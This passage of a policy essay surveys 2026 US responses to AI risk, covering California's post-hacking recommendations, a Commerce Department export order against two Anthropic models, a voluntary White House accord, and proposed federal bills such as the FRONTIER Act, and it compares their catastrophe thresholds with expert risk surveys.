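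After the hackings of summer 2026, Newsom changed his mind about some of what he had vetoed. He ordered state agencies to plan tougher rules, and in November he released their recommendations. They include emergency shutdowns, licensed auditors, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical incidents, and state power to limit the use of AI to design new AI. The recommendations aren't binding unless the legislature passes them.

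The federal government has been much less consistent. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company switched both models off for all customers in response. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The government cited national security. Anthropic said it had received no specific details but believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports the company's objection that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry.

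This order arguably has all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor think call for stronger justification. It was meant to prevent future misuse, it affected a company and its customers, and the executive branch issued it without new legislation. Yet the public got less explanation for it than for California's reporting rules.

In September the White House took a lighter approach. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method. The signatories justify the accord by saying that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. The Western Journal's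 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump has also set up a group of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Congress may go further. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Members have proposed nearly every measure discussed here. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Other bills would make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech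 Policy Roundup* that one of the members who wrote the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. None of these bills had become law by the start of December.

Officials have explained these measures by pointing to break-ins, weapons-related abilities and national security. They cite no expert survey in the public statements described here, although surveys may appear in hearings or supporting documents. Stated probabilities may still have had an indirect influence. Newsom issued his September order shortly after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alarmed the public, and CalMatters describes the order as a response to both that alarm and the hackings.

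Legislators don't need the surveys, partly because they have set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it involves 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The Forecasting Research Institute sets its threshold at a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. The institute's experts think it more likely than not that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so a legislator who wants to prevent an event of that size doesn't have to defend the 5% estimate.
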